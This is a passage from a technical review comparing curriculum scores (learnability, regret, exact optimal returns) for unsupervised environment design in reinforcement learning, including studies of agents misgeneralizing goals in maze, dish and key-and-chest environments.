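Learnability and regret are nearly equal on levels the agent usually solves. At a success rate of 90%, learnability is 0.09 and regret is 0.1. At 10%, learnability is still 0.09 but regret is 0.9. Learnability is therefore a poor estimate of regret on hard levels. Rutherford and colleagues use it to find levels where the agent can improve now, not to estimate regret, which measures how far the agent is from the best possible result.

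The difference matters most when the success rate is zero. Suppose the agent masters every solvable level except L4, which it never solves. Learnability is then zero on every level, but the agent's worst-case regret is still 1. SFL ranks L4 no higher than a level the agent has mastered or the impossible L5. The agent can still make progress if practice on other levels helps it solve L4 once, or if L4 is among the random levels in the training batch. With the JaxNav settings, SFL trains on no random levels, so only practice on other levels can help.

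Learnability can also stay high when there is nothing to learn. In the two mazes with an invisible goal, an agent that guesses will turn the right way half the time. If a correct turn counts as a success, the agent's learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value, however long it trains. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, success and failure, but these mazes meet both conditions. For tasks with a wider range of returns, they suggest using the variance of the agent's return, but that measure would have the same problem.

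They also tested whether the shape of the score matters, or whether it is enough to exclude levels with success rates of 0 and 1. Giving the remaining levels the same score worked less well than scoring them by p(1−p), but better than the replay methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from excluding the levels with success rates of 0 and 1.

A score close to true regret, which is highest for rarely solved levels but zero for those never solved, did about as well as p(1−p) in JaxNav, where p is the success rate, but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that rises with the success rate did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to p(1−p) in XLand-Minigrid. Of these three scores, only p(1−p) did well in both tasks. The peak does not have to be at p = 0.5, since moving it to 0.6 gave slightly better results in JaxNav.

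### What later work confirms and disputes

Mead and colleagues accept the main criticism of PVL and MaxMC, but their 2026 results for SFL are mixed. In ordinary mazes, agents trained with SFL solved 88% of test episodes, more than agents trained on random levels or with PLR using MaxMC, but slightly fewer than agents trained with PLR using MNA.

SFL's solve rate in mazes that required a key was 68%. This was better than random levels and far better than PLR with MaxMC, but well below the 90% for ACCEL with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may be insufficient here because it uses only the outcome of an episode. SFL's agents did learn to use the key, since they solved between 85% and 98% of episodes in the three layouts with four rooms. In the three most winding mazes, they solved only 30% to 60%.

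In Sokoban, SFL solved only 2% of test episodes, while ACCEL with MaxMC solved 51%. A likely reason is that SFL gives a score of zero to levels the agent never solves. Because so many Sokoban levels are impossible, SFL may find very few with a positive score when the agent is untrained. ACCEL can edit the first levels its agent solves, whereas SFL starts again from random levels each time. However, Mead and colleagues used their maze settings for Sokoban without tuning them, so SFL might do somewhat better with other settings.

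The 2024 criticism of PVL and MaxMC has therefore held up better than the idea that learnability should replace regret. SFL's advantage depends on random generation producing enough levels of the kind the agent solves on some attempts but not others. Rutherford and colleagues warned that random generation may become infeasible when the space of levels is very large.

### Training with the exact optimal return

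The 2025 study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows most directly what using an exact optimal return can change. They compared two regret estimates, one that subtracts the agent's measured average return on a level from the best return achieved there so far, and one that subtracts it from the exact optimal return. Only this reference return differs between the estimates, so any difference in the results comes from it.

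The study used three environments in which an agent can learn the wrong goal. In the first, the maze, the mouse may learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse has to collect keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. In the few levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time.

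In the first two environments, the optimal return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor and d is the length of the shortest path to the cheese. If no path exists, the optimal return is zero. In the third environment, calculating the optimal return also requires finding the best order for collecting the keys and opening the chests.

The experiments varied the share of training levels that reveal a wrong goal from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. Agents were trained on random levels, with Robust PLR or with ACCEL, then tested on the revealing levels. When training used random levels, about 10% of them had to be revealing for agents to avoid the wrong goal in the first and third environments, and about 1% in the second.

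When ACCEL used the exact optimum to compute regret, it avoided the wrong goal in all three environments at every share above zero. When the best return so far replaced the optimum, replay still helped in the first two environments. In the environment with keys and chests, however, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels, and the estimate selected the revealing levels no more often than they occurred at random.

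The researchers' explanation is that high returns are hard to reach by chance when there are only three chests. In both kinds of level, the mouse can open at most three chests, because each chest uses up a key. As an invented example that ignores discounting, suppose the mouse averages 2 on a common level and has once scored 3. Its estimated regret is 1, which is correct. If it always scores 1 on a revealing level, its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is 2. ACCEL then makes more levels like the common one, which may be why it did even worse than PLR.

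This is good evidence that errors in the reference return can ruin a curriculum, at least for replay methods. It also suggests that a best-so-far estimate can work in simpler tasks if it uses measured returns. MaxMC also starts from the best return so far but subtracts a predicted value, which Rutherford and colleagues suspected caused its errors.

The exact optimum still can't help with levels that never appear. When the share of revealing levels was zero, ACCEL could avoid the wrong goal only if its edits could create such levels. Robust PLR also protected less against the wrong goal as these levels became rarer.

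The mouse could also see the entire maze, so this study avoids the problem that Beukman and colleagues found with exact regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in an appendix that, for an agent with a limited view, their guarantee weakens when the regret that no available policy can remove is larger on the worst-case levels than on the levels the agent will face after training. A test in a partly visible environment should therefore calculate two references if possible: the best return for a policy that knows the level, and the best average return for a policy with the agent's view. In the mazes with an invisible goal, the first is 1 and the second is 0.

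### The missing test of the antagonist

None of the papers discussed so far compares an antagonist's estimate with the exact regret on each level, though such a test may exist elsewhere. Rutherford and colleagues tested scores from a single agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used past returns and exact optima, and they mention estimating the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does, as future work.

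The closest evidence is PAIRED's failure in the mazes with keys, though Mead and colleagues inferred that the antagonist was weak there and did not measure it. Running saved antagonists on solvable mazes that require the key would test their explanation directly.

The environment with keys and chests would also suit such a test, because it has an exact optimum and the best-so-far estimate is known to fail there. An antagonist could give a better estimate if it learned a general skill on common levels and used it on the revealing ones. If it instead learned to collect keys for their own sake, like the protagonist, the estimated regret would be too low on those levels.
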